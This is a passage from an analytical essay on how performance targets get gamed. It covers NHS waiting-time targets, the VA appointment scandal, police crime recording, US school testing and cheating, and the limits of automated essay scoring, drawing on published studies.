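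Metrics also restrain arbitrary power. The Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew had plenty of local knowledge, but a fixed formula would have treated her better. Metrics let outsiders hold professionals to account as well. An applicant whose parents are lawyers could always ask them about law schools, while one who knew no lawyers may have learned more from a crude ranking than from the brochures. Nguyen describes applicants thinking hard about what they valued before the rankings arrived, which may fit the lawyers' children better than the applicants who knew no lawyers.

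Nguyen accepts part of this. He thinks that large-scale measurement works well for things that are stable across contexts, that a mechanical method can count, and that involve no choice about values, such as whether an antibiotic kills bacteria. He supports shared targets for cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, and proposes "value federalism", in which people set some values together on a large scale and others locally or for themselves. His condition that the measurement involve no choice about values may be too strict. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that seismologists succeeded in quantifying earthquake size, a value-laden concept, because they kept the values of interested parties out of the measure.

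Capture can sometimes be useful. Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who may find a good reason for every drink if she weighs each one on its merits. She does better if a simple count of sober days replaces her subtler reasoning. Ridge extends this to any situation in which decisions that are sensible one at a time add up to a bad result. In a hospital, skipping one hand wash saves a few seconds and rarely harms anyone, so the hospital may prefer nurses who wash every time without weighing the question. The argument works because the rule tracks the goal closely, which is much less true of a call score.

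A narrow aim can even serve a richer purpose. In a passage of *The Score* reproduced in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), Nguyen describes how trying to catch fish makes him notice the insects, the birds and the rhythm of a river. He goes fishing in order to notice these things, even though his aim while fishing is to catch fish. An adviser trying to raise her score might likewise start to listen more closely to her customers, if the score directs her attention to them rather than to the phrases that the software rewards.

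Neth raises a more general objection. He agrees with Nguyen that proxies distort our values, but adds that they do so by definition, since a proxy leaves something out. When the full value is too complicated to measure, people may still decide better with a proxy than without one. Showing that a metric distorts a value therefore doesn't show that using it is bad overall.

Nguyen's argument can accommodate this, because he says that choosing our own values leads to values that suit us better, not that it is good in itself. Whether it does is partly a question of fact, and depends on what people would do without the metric. Law schools that had worked out a mission to suit their communities had something to lose. An agency whose officials decided by habit or prejudice would have less to lose, and might gain from a rough number even if its staff came to believe in it. But once they believed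 in it, they would be slow to notice if it stopped working.

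## What targets did in public services

England's National Health Service (NHS) stood to gain from a rough measure, because long waits for planned operations had been a problem for about 40 years and doctors' judgment had not shortened them. From 2000 the government set a few crude targets for hospitals and ambulance services and punished managers who missed them. Scotland had followed the same health policies until 1999 but did not copy the penalties, so researchers can compare the two.

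### Stars, targets and dismissed managers

Local organizations called trusts run the NHS's hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust in England. About 50 measures went into the rating, but a handful of key targets mattered most. Managers of low-rated trusts faced public shaming and could lose their jobs, while managers of high-rated trusts gained more independence and could keep some of the money they saved. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the system with Soviet production quotas and calls it "targets and terror".

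Three of the targets set time limits:

- Emergency departments had to treat and discharge patients, or admit them to a ward, within four hours. The share of patients for whom they had to manage this rose each year.
- Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes.
- No patient was to wait longer than a fixed maximum for a planned operation. The maximum was 18 months in March 2001 and fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

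Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 percent of emergency patients stayed longer than four hours. In the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more patients were coming. By March 2003 hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for an operation, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

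The penalties seem to have mattered more than the measurement. The eight-minute standard dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services met it for only 40 percent of the most urgent calls. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

### Three kinds of gaming

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet factories and look for them in the NHS. They use "gaming" broadly, to include neglecting unmeasured work.

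A ratchet effect arises when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who does unusually well gets a harder target, so she holds back. According to one economist of the Soviet system, a wise factory director would meet 105 percent of the plan but never 125. For English health care, Bevan and Hood cite only a study of cost targets in the 1990s, so the evidence of a ratchet effect there is thin.

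A threshold effect arises when everyone faces the same cutoff. Under the eight-minute standard, an ambulance that arrived after 8 minutes and 10 seconds counted the same as one that arrived after 40 minutes. A service that reached 75 percent of calls in time gained little by reaching 80 percent, or by getting to the remaining quarter sooner. English services did aim for 75 percent and not much more. There were also strong allegations that some had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where an ambulance can reach more people in eight minutes, which would leave rural patients waiting longer while the service still met the target.

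It is hard to prevent both effects at once, because targets based on each trust's own past results encourage managers to hold back, while a shared target encourages trusts to do just enough to meet it.

Bevan and Hood's third kind of gaming, distorted output, means meeting the target at the expense of something it doesn't cover, or only on paper. The clearest sign came from ambulance records. If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly with each extra minute. The health service's regulator found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. The records of such a service had a tall spike at the eight-minute target and a shortage just after it, which strongly implies that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes.

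Emergency departments had more ways to meet their limits:

- Managers brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the period in which the government measured waits.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls in the meantime.
- To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, some put gurneys in hallways and counted them as beds.

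In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misremember how long they waited, but 19 points is a large gap to explain that way.

The worst documented harm occurred at a major hospital. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that the hospital had met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

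Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody had checked the data systematically. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three (7 percent), while a third of ambulance services had altered times. Most other cases came to light by chance. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to identify all three kinds of gaming across the government's wider system of targets.

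### England compared with Scotland

To find out whether patients were better off overall, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the penalties. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* subtracts the change in Scotland between 1997 and 2004 from the change in England, which cancels out anything that affected both countries equally. Relative to Scotland, the proportion of waiting patients in England who had waited more than six months fell by about 20 percent, the proportion who had waited more than nine months by about 35 percent, and the proportion who had waited more than a year by about 60 percent.

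Scotland's published figures had suggested that its patients waited less than England's, but they left out several groups, including people who had deferred an admission and people whom hospitals classed as low priority. In December 2002 the excluded patients made up 28 percent of everyone waiting. Scotland appeared to meet its own 12-month limit but would have missed it under England's counting rules. A government can therefore make its figures look better without threatening anyone's job.

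A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked at how long patients had waited by the time they had their operation. Its estimates imply the following changes, in days, between the two years before Scotland took over its own health policy and the first four years of the targets.

| Wait for a planned operation | Change in Scotland | Change in England | Difference |
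|---|---|---|---|
| Middle patient | +3.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Average | +8.2 | −4.5 | −12.7 |
| Patient who waited longer than 90 percent of others | +34.4 | −21.0 | −55.4 |

The targets covered the patients with the longest waits, and those patients gained. For the middle patient, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. In the bottom two rows, more than half of the difference comes from waits getting longer in Scotland, so the result depends on whether England's waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Trends similar to Scotland's in Wales and Northern Ireland suggest that they would have.

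England was also spending more on health care at the time. In the earlier study, the effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for staff numbers. They could not separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the threat to managers' jobs.

The multitask model predicts that hospitals would shorten waits by letting other work get worse, and Propper and colleagues looked for several signs of this. English hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned care than expected from the Scottish trend, without admitting fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. They also found no evidence that the targets had led hospitals to treat long-waiting patients ahead of urgent cases, as doctors had feared.

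The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a typical rate of 1.7 percent. Some of that fall may reflect a change in the mix of patients, since hospitals were admitting more people for planned operations, who rarely die. The drop for heart attack patients is more convincing, at 2.1 points from a typical rate of 15.8 percent.

Propper and colleagues found manipulation of waiting lists in English hospitals. A hospital could suspend a patient, which stopped the clock on her wait, or remove her from the list altogether. The researchers compared hospitals by the proportion of waiting patients who would breach the waiting-time limit unless treated within the next three months. When that proportion was one percentage point higher, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, removed 14 more and suspended 8 more.

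Some of these removals were probably legitimate, since lists contain people who have died, moved away or had the operation elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the practice was either better list management or too rare to affect patients' health overall. But they measured only the health of patients who had been treated. A patient whom a hospital wrongly removed may never have had the operation, and the death rates would then not include her.

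Propper and colleagues suggest three reasons why the side effects were so small. Almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have worked harder toward a goal they shared. The government announced the limits years ahead and tightened them annually, which gave hospitals reason to reorganize rather than make a single rushed effort. The new money also made reorganizing easier.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

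Recorded times in emergency departments bunched just under four hours, as ambulance times did just under eight minutes, although less sharply. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used this bunching to estimate the limit's effects. Without a limit, the number of patients should fall smoothly as the wait gets longer. Researchers can estimate that smooth curve from waits well away from four hours and treat the extra patients just before the limit as those whom hospitals hurried. They can then compare those patients' outcomes with what the same kind of curve would predict.

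By this method, the policy shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and cut their death rate by 14 percent. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people to the hospital, no doubt partly to meet the time target. Without the fall in deaths, those increases would look like a distortion of care.

The study does not establish why deaths fell. Gruber and his co-authors compared groups of patients and found that deaths fell most in the groups whose waits had fallen most, not in those whose admissions had risen most. But they acknowledge in a summary for VoxEU that this comparison is not causal. The method also assumes that recorded times are accurate. If staff altered some of them, the true saving in time was smaller than 21 minutes, but altered records could not have caused the fall in deaths.

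Jones and colleagues studied two years of complete records from English emergency departments and found about one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who waited between six and eight hours. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used this result to argue against a plan to abolish the four-hour limit.

The eight-minute and four-hour spikes therefore mean different things. An ambulance crew still on the road at eight minutes can do almost nothing to meet the target except alter the record, but a doctor whose patient has waited three and a half hours can still order the scan or find the bed. Bunching shows that people are responding to a target, but it takes other evidence to tell whether they are improving the service or altering the records.

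### Mid Staffordshire

The same four-hour limit applied at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, where patients went without basic care between 2005 and 2009. In 2005 its board decided to seek foundation trust status, a form of independence from central control. To get it, a trust had to show that its finances were sound and that it met targets such as those for waiting times (Bidgood 2013, *NHS standards*). Stafford received the status in February 2008, while the failures in care continued.

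A regulator's investigation in 2009 described the limit's effects in the emergency department. Receptionists without medical training judged how urgent new cases were, and managers pulled doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were about to exceed the limit. Two senior nurses later lost their licenses for falsifying patients' times. The trust had also set out to save £10 million in one year and cut more than 150 jobs, so there were too few staff for the work as they rushed to meet the limit.

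Robert Francis, the lawyer who chaired the public inquiry, heard more than 250 witnesses. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, he mainly blamed the trust's board, which did not listen to patients, did not correct known problems and tolerated poor standards. He said this failure was "in part the consequence" of focusing on national access targets, balancing the budget and becoming a foundation trust. The Guardian's *NHS culture at Mid Staffs that tolerated low standards and sold patients short* (2013) quotes him on a culture of "doing the system's business – not that of the patients".

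Francis treated targets as a contributing cause, less important than the failures of the people in charge. That seems about right, since every hospital in England had the same targets and few failed so badly. But the targets also helped to hide the failure. The trust's figures reassured the officials who examined its application, and local oversight committees found nothing wrong. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), high death rates gave some warning, but the truth emerged mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

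Stafford is consistent with the 14 percent fall in deaths, which Gruber and colleagues estimated as an average across many hospitals. Deaths can fall on average despite a disaster at one hospital that has cut its staff and stopped listening.

### Waits for veterans and crimes that went unrecorded

In England, outsiders could at least compare the hospitals' figures with other evidence. For years, the waiting times recorded at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs meant almost nothing. From 2011, the department's goal was to see patients within 14 days of the date they wanted, and the results counted toward managers' performance reviews and bonuses. The clerks who booked the appointments also entered the dates patients wanted. If the next free slot was three months away, a clerk could offer it, enter it as the desired date, and record a wait of zero days.

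In 2014 a retired doctor alleged that veterans in Phoenix had died while waiting on unofficial lists. That May, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed that records were false. About 1,700 veterans waiting for an appointment in Phoenix were not on the official list. In a sample of 226 patients, the average wait for a first appointment was 115 days, but the department had recorded an average of 24. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the inspector general's findings.

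The inspector general's final report, in August, was more cautious about the deaths. It identified 28 patients affected by clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths. A nationwide audit by the department found that 13 percent of booking clerks had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. It also found that the 14-day goal was unattainable because the department had too few staff for its patients. The department then removed the goal from employees' performance plans.

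Police forces in England and Wales recorded the crime figures by which governments and the public judged them. In November 2014 the police inspectorate compared more than 10,000 reports from the public with what officers had written down. It estimated that forces failed to record 19 percent of the crimes people reported, or over 800,000 a year. The proportion was 26 percent for sexual offenses and 33 percent for violence.

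The inspectors blamed mainly poor knowledge of the recording rules, weak supervision and workload, and said that pressure to improve the figures had distorted recording in some forces. A parliamentary committee had gone further that April, concluding that numerical targets erode the quality of police data and distort what officers do. The inspectors had better data, while the committee relied heavily on testimony from serving and former officers. But it's hard to see how carelessness alone would leave out so many violent crimes in particular. Violent crimes may be left out more often because they often require an officer to judge what happened, which leaves more room for both honest mistakes and judgments made to improve the figures.

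### What the results depended on

| Target | Who recorded the result | Who checked it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance within eight minutes | The ambulance service | A regulator, after the event | Whether the patient survived |
| Emergency stay under four hours | The hospital | A survey of patients | Care during the four hours |
| Maximum wait for an operation | The hospital | Spot checks at 41 trusts | Follow-up visits, patients taken off the list |
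| Veteran's appointment within 14 days | The clinic's clerks | Federal auditors, with little effect | The wait before the "desired" date |
| Fewer recorded crimes | The police force | Outside audits, which lapsed around 2007 | Crimes that nobody wrote down |

In every case the organization under pressure recorded its own result, yet the outcomes ranged from fewer deaths to near-worthless data. Part of the reason is that meeting a target could either help or harm the work that wasn't measured. Pressure to move emergency patients along quickly also helped keep them alive. To meet its target, the eye hospital gave new patients appointments that follow-up patients needed.

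A target's effect also depended on whether staff could meet it by doing the work. English hospitals had new money and several years' notice, so many could treat people sooner. Clerks at a veterans' clinic with no free appointments for three months could comply only by entering a false date.

Sharp cutoffs encourage gaming because a tiny change in the record turns a failure into a success. In 2017 England replaced its eight-minute ambulance standard. For the most urgent calls, services must now average 7 minutes or less and reach 90 percent of patients within 15. Recording an 8:10 response as 7:59 barely changes the average, and a very late ambulance now raises it. The 15-minute target is still a cutoff, but far fewer calls fall near it.

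Independent checking had its clearest effect in policing. A national survey asks people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. From about 2007, when regular outside audits of police records stopped, recorded crime fell roughly twice as fast as crime measured by the survey. After the 2014 report, inspectors began auditing forces one by one, and by the early 2020s forces were recording more than 90 percent of reported crimes. Recorded violence rose steeply over those years, partly because officers were recording more of it.

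In 2012, over a year before the scandal, federal auditors told the Department of Veterans Affairs that its waiting times were unreliable, but the department did not act on the warning. Bevan and Hood suggest that officials who take credit for improved figures have little reason to look for errors in them. This may explain the department's inaction, and also why England's health ministry left what they call an "audit hole" in its own system. They recommend an independent body to check performance data, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure, as when drivers don't know which speed cameras are switched on.

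### League tables and AI

The star ratings ended in 2005 but the targets remained, and by 2008 the maximum wait for an operation was 18 weeks, according to OHE. England last met the four-hour standard in July 2015, according to a BBC analysis cited in The Spectator's *We don't need targets to know the NHS is failing* (2024). In June 2024, the NHS in England was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets, according to Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024). Hospitals were still recording and publishing all of these numbers, so publishing them was not enough to keep waits down. Nuffield Trust argues for fewer targets, set according to how much care the NHS can provide.

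The penalties are now returning. In September 2025 the government published league tables that rank 205 English trusts on measures such as waiting times, patient safety and finances. Top trusts gain more freedom over their budgets, and leaders of persistently failing ones can lose pay. A trust that runs a deficit can't get a high rating, however good its care is. Commentary in Health Policy Insight had predicted the return of "Targets And Terror", driven by the government's promise to restore the 18-week limit by 2029. Stafford's board was pursuing a similar combination of waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and greater independence in 2005, although the new tables also include measures of safety.

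So far, the documented uses of AI around these targets are modest. In December 2025 the government said that 50 NHS organizations were using a tool that predicts how many emergency patients will arrive, so that managers can plan staff and beds. Such a tool helps hospitals meet the four-hour limit by treating patients sooner, as the new money did in the 2000s, and it doesn't score anyone.

A second project, which the government announced in June 2025, would use AI to search hospital data for signs of unsafe care and send inspectors where it found them. The first part covers maternity units and looks for unusually high rates of stillbirth, newborn death and brain injury. These rates are much closer to the goal of safe care than waiting times are. A high rate leads to an investigation rather than a penalty, so hospitals have less reason to game the figures.

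It has a weakness that Bevan and Hood saw in a proposal to catch murderous doctors from death records. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients, and a statistical check of past data would have singled him out in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing whenever he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold for being flagged, he would probably have stayed under it. Maternity staff have no such motive, but a hospital that fears an inspection might still change how it classifies a borderline case.

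AI may be most useful for filling gaps in the auditing of reported figures. In 2014, police inspectors had to work through thousands of reports to estimate how many crimes had gone unrecorded. Software could transcribe every call to the police and list those that describe a crime with no matching record. It could also compare the arrival times that ambulance crews report with the vehicle's satellite position. These checks are about whether something happened, and language models are better at determining this than at judging quality. The inspectorate would have to run the checks itself, because a force that ran its own could adjust the records before anyone else saw the list.

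## High-stakes testing and automated scoring in schools

England's survey of crime victims let researchers see when police figures had gone wrong, and American schools have a similar check. A sample of students takes the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test on which nobody's job, bonus or graduation depends. Researchers can compare its results with those of state tests that do carry consequences, so schools provide some of the best evidence on how setting targets for a measure affects it.

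### How No Child Left Behind worked

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required every state to test students in reading and math each year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Each state wrote its own tests, chose its own pass mark, and set a target pass rate that had to rise to 100 percent by 2014. A school missed the target if its students as a whole or any sizable group, such as Black students or students from poor families, fell short.

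Schools that received federal money for poor students then faced growing penalties. After two years of missing the target they had to let students transfer, and after three they had to offer free tutoring. If a school kept missing the target, the district had to replace staff or reorganize the school. In 2015 Congress replaced the law with one that kept the tests but left most of the consequences to the states.

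### Four ways to raise a score

A math test of 40 questions stands in for a year of math, much as a poll of a thousand voters stands in for a country. If a campaign gave special attention to those thousand voters, the poll would stop predicting the election. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, has spent much of his career separating the ways a school can raise its scores. Four of them matter most here:

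- Working harder. Teachers teach the whole subject better or for longer. Students learn more and their scores rise.
- Reallocating. Teachers move time toward the topics and subjects on the test. Whether students gain depends on what they lose.
- Coaching. Teachers concentrate on incidental features of the test. If the questions on slope always show a line that rises from left to right, students practice only lines like that.
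- Cheating. Teachers change answers on the sheets, give answers away or allow extra time.

People call both reallocating and coaching "teaching to the test", though reallocating can be sensible and coaching rarely is. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that doesn't reflect better knowledge of the subject.

In a survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research organization in Washington, 62 percent of school districts said they had increased elementary school time for reading or math since the No Child Left Behind law began, and 44 percent said they had cut time for other subjects. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar shift within subjects. When a test covered only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on more demanding ones.

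Test preparation can do harm even if scores remain a good guide to who knows more. The economist Derek Neal, writing in Education Next, imagines that every school spends three weeks each spring on test practice that builds few lasting skills. The ranking of schools would hardly change, because they all did the same thing, but every student would have lost three weeks of teaching. Neal adds that the loss is greater in good schools, where teachers would otherwise have used the time better.

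### Gains that didn't carry over

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district that had changed its commercial test after 1986. Teachers there felt strong pressure to raise scores, although the district imposed none of the formal penalties that became common later. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. Scores are in grade equivalents, so 3.7 is the typical score of a student in the seventh month of third grade.

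| Median school's math score | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | not in use |
| 1987 | not in use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

Scores fell when the new test was introduced and recovered within a few years, but by then students scored four months lower on the old test than their predecessors had. If better math teaching had caused the recovery, scores on the old test should have risen somewhat too. The old test also had easier norms, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the gap between scores on the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

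Low motivation on a test that didn't count can't explain much of the gap. The researchers gave another group a second version of the district's own test, also without consequences, and the typical student scored at the 78th percentile in math on both versions. A third group took a test that covered the same content with open-ended questions. After an adjustment for the harder format, they scored at the 46th percentile in math, compared with the 61st on the district's test. The gaps were smaller in reading, and one comparison between typical schools showed none.

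Richard Phelps, who defends high-stakes testing, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for score inflation is thin. The study by Koretz and colleagues is the first of three pieces of evidence he lists. It doesn't name the tests, and others can't repeat it in the same district because the researchers promised the district anonymity. But the same pattern appears in public data. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared fourth graders' reading scores in Texas in 1994 and 1998. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 standard deviations and students of color gained 0.15. On the state's test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Scores on the state's test also suggested that students of color were catching up with white students, but NAEP scores did not.

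NAEP can also confirm that some gains are real. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states where No Child Left Behind introduced penalties for schools with states that already had them. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' NAEP math scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, a respectable gain, but they found no improvement in reading.

### Students near the pass mark

A pass rate is a cruder proxy than the scores it comes from. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and each hour of tutoring raises one student's score by a point. A teacher with ten hours can give two each to five students at 58, who will then pass, or all ten to one student at 30, who will still fail. The total gain in points is the same, but the pass rate rises only in the first case.

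Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this in Chicago in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They compared fifth graders tested just after No Child Left Behind took effect with earlier students who had similar third-grade scores. Scores rose among students in the middle of the range, but there was little or no gain for roughly the lowest-scoring fifth, who had almost no chance of passing. Chicago's own 1996 reforms had produced a similar pattern. Neal and Schanzenbach also found that the gains moved with the pass mark, which is hard to explain except by teachers shifting their attention.

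### Cheating in Chicago and Atlanta

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) uses every answer that Chicago students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the district's multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000. When a teacher alters answer sheets, her students' scores tend to jump and then fall back the next year, and their answers tend to contain odd patterns, such as identical blocks of answers across many students. Either can happen by chance, but both should rarely happen together in an honest classroom.

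Suppose, for illustration, that 4 percent of classes with normal answer patterns show the jump and fall in scores, and 5 percent of classes without a jump have odd answer patterns. If the two were unrelated among honest teachers, about 2 classes in 1,000 would show both. If 45 in 1,000 do, at least 43 of their teachers probably cheated. This is a minimum because careful cheaters leave fainter traces.

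Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago elementary classrooms a year. In 1996 the district began putting low-scoring schools on probation and holding back students who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low achievers, but not in others. It was less common in classes with more students whose scores didn't count.

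Chicago later used the method to choose classes for retesting. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the retest of more than 100 classrooms that spring. Scores fell steeply in the classes the method had marked as suspicious, while classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. Inexpensive computation helped counter gaming here, but it would have been of little use to a principal who didn't want to know about cheating.

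Atlanta's school district set each school a test target that rose every year, and principals who missed it could lose their jobs. Its superintendent, Beverly Hall, was named National Superintendent of the Year in 2009. After *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* questioned some of the gains, the state counted erasures and found classrooms with implausible numbers of wrong answers changed to right ones. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. The district's leaders seem not to have wanted to know about the cheating. The investigators described a culture of fear in which the district punished people who reported it. Hall denied wrongdoing and died before she could stand trial. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

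Computer-based tests scored by an outside company would have made most of this impossible, because the teachers would never have held the answer sheets. But such tests do nothing to prevent coaching, which is legal and probably much more common.

### Test scores and adult earnings

The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) found evidence that test scores are not mostly noise and coaching. They used school and tax records for more than a million children in a large city to study whether teachers who raise scores also improve their students' later lives. They estimated each teacher's value-added, which is how much her students' scores rise compared with those of similar students. Students of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college and earned more. One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation better raised earnings at age 28 by about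 1.3 percent. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime earnings by about $250,000 in present value.

Students aren't assigned to teachers at random, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at what happened when teachers moved. When a strong teacher left a grade, the next group's scores fell by about as much as her value-added estimate predicted. The economist Jesse Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina. He argued that the students also change when teachers move, and that the estimated long-run effects depend on which student differences the researcher adjusts for. The debate is more about how large the effect is than whether it exists.

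This is strong evidence that a test score can be a useful proxy, but weaker evidence that it would make a good target, because the district gave it little weight in judging teachers during most of those years. Chetty and colleagues warned that using scores to judge teachers might lead them to teach to the test or cheat, which would make value-added a worse guide.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) examines the effects of accountability pressure in Texas, which began rating its schools in 1993 and later became the model for the federal law. A high school's rating depended mainly on its lowest pass rate for any student group in any subject, which was nearly always math. To avoid the rating "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25 percent in 1995, and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50 percent in 2000.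 A school needed a much higher pass rate to be rated "Recognized".

Because the standards rose, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next, even with similar students. Deming and colleagues compared successive groups of students within each school and found effects mainly among those who had failed a state exam in eighth grade.

| Effect on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School with a chance of "Recognized" |
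|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade math on time | +4.7 points | no clear change |
| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

The schools at risk of the lowest rating were large, and on average only 56 percent of their students had passed the eighth-grade math exam, so they couldn't avoid that rating without teaching many students more math. Their students took more math courses, including advanced ones, which seems to account for most of the gain in degrees and earnings. The schools hoping for "Recognized" were smaller, and on average 84 percent of their students had already passed. Such a school could improve its rating by moving a few weak students into special education, where their scores didn't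 count. Those students then took easier courses, and years later they earned about 5 percent less than similar students.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that the gains and losses of low-scoring students roughly cancel out, because the strong schools had fewer such students to harm. It recommends that governments enforce a minimum standard instead of ranking schools. The study compares more pressure with less inside one system, so it can't show whether Texas would have been better off without ratings. It does show that some real learning occurred alongside the score inflation that Klein and colleagues found. Both can happen on the same test, because a school under pressure to raise math scores may coach students for the test and also teach them more math.

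### Kentucky's expensive test

One response to tests that leave out writing, argument and problem solving is to test those skills too, as Kentucky tried to do in the 1990s. Its new test relied on written answers, collections of students' work and group tasks, and for several years multiple-choice questions didn't count toward schools' scores.

Kentucky's test cost more than $100 million over four years, according to Education Week (1997), and critics called it slow and unreliable. The state fired its contractor after a processing error produced wrong scores. The new format also didn't prevent score inflation. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth graders' reading scores rose sharply on the state's test but slipped slightly on NAEP. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers credited their schools'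 gains much more to practice and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge.

Yet Kentucky's test may have improved teaching. George Hillocks compared writing instruction in five states for *The Testing Trap* (2002). He found that teachers in Texas and Illinois drilled students in a five-paragraph formula that did well on their states' short timed essays. In Kentucky, where students submitted a collection of pieces, teachers taught more kinds of writing and gave students more time to revise. A richer test can therefore be better to teach toward even if its score gains are unreliable. If AI removes the cost, more states could afford the kind of test that Kentucky couldn't sustain.

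### How a machine scores an essay

Older scoring engines calculate a score from measurable features of an essay, such as its length, the rarity of its words and its grammatical errors. Developers measure these features in essays that people have scored, then find the weights that best reproduce the human scores. A new essay's score is the weighted total of its features. E-rater, from the testing company ETS, works roughly like this. ETS said it could score 16,000 essays in 20 seconds.

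Automated scoring engines can agree with human scorers about as often as the scorers agree with each other, because good writers tend to write more and use a wider vocabulary. But length and rare words don't themselves make an essay good, so a writer can add them to raise the score without improving the essay. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, told *The New York Times* in 2012 that e-rater had given a sound 567-word essay a 5 out of 6 and a 716-word essay padded with nonsensical sentences a 6. An essay could also claim that the War of 1812 began in 1945 without losing points, because e-rater didn't check facts.

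In 2014 Perelman and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, a program that writes pages of grammatical gibberish from up to three keywords. A commercial scoring engine gave one of its essays, about privacy, 5.4 out of 6. ETS replied that a person also scores each essay on its graduate admissions exam. Its researchers later built a filter that recognizes BABEL essays almost perfectly, but a student who pads her essay with impressive words by hand would probably get past it. In 2018 Australia's education ministers dropped a plan to have machines score the national writing test, after criticism that included a report by Perelman.

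### Texas

In 2023 Texas redesigned its state test, STAAR, limiting multiple-choice questions to 75 percent of the points and asking for far more writing. Scoring the written answers by hand took about 6,000 temporary workers. In 2024 the state needed fewer than 2,000, because an automated engine scored every answer first and people rescored about a quarter. *The Texas Tribune* reported that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

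Developers had trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. It passed an answer to a person when it had low confidence in its score, or when the answer contained something unusual, such as slang or a language other than English. Some other answers, chosen at random, also went to people as a check. The state's education agency objected to the term AI and stressed that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, didn't learn from one answer to the next.

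Districts learned of the change after the state had used the engine on the December 2023 exams. About eight in ten written answers on the second-year high school English exam received zero points, compared with about a quarter that spring. The agency pointed out that many students who test in December are retaking an exam they failed, which explains some of the difference, though districts couldn't tell how much.

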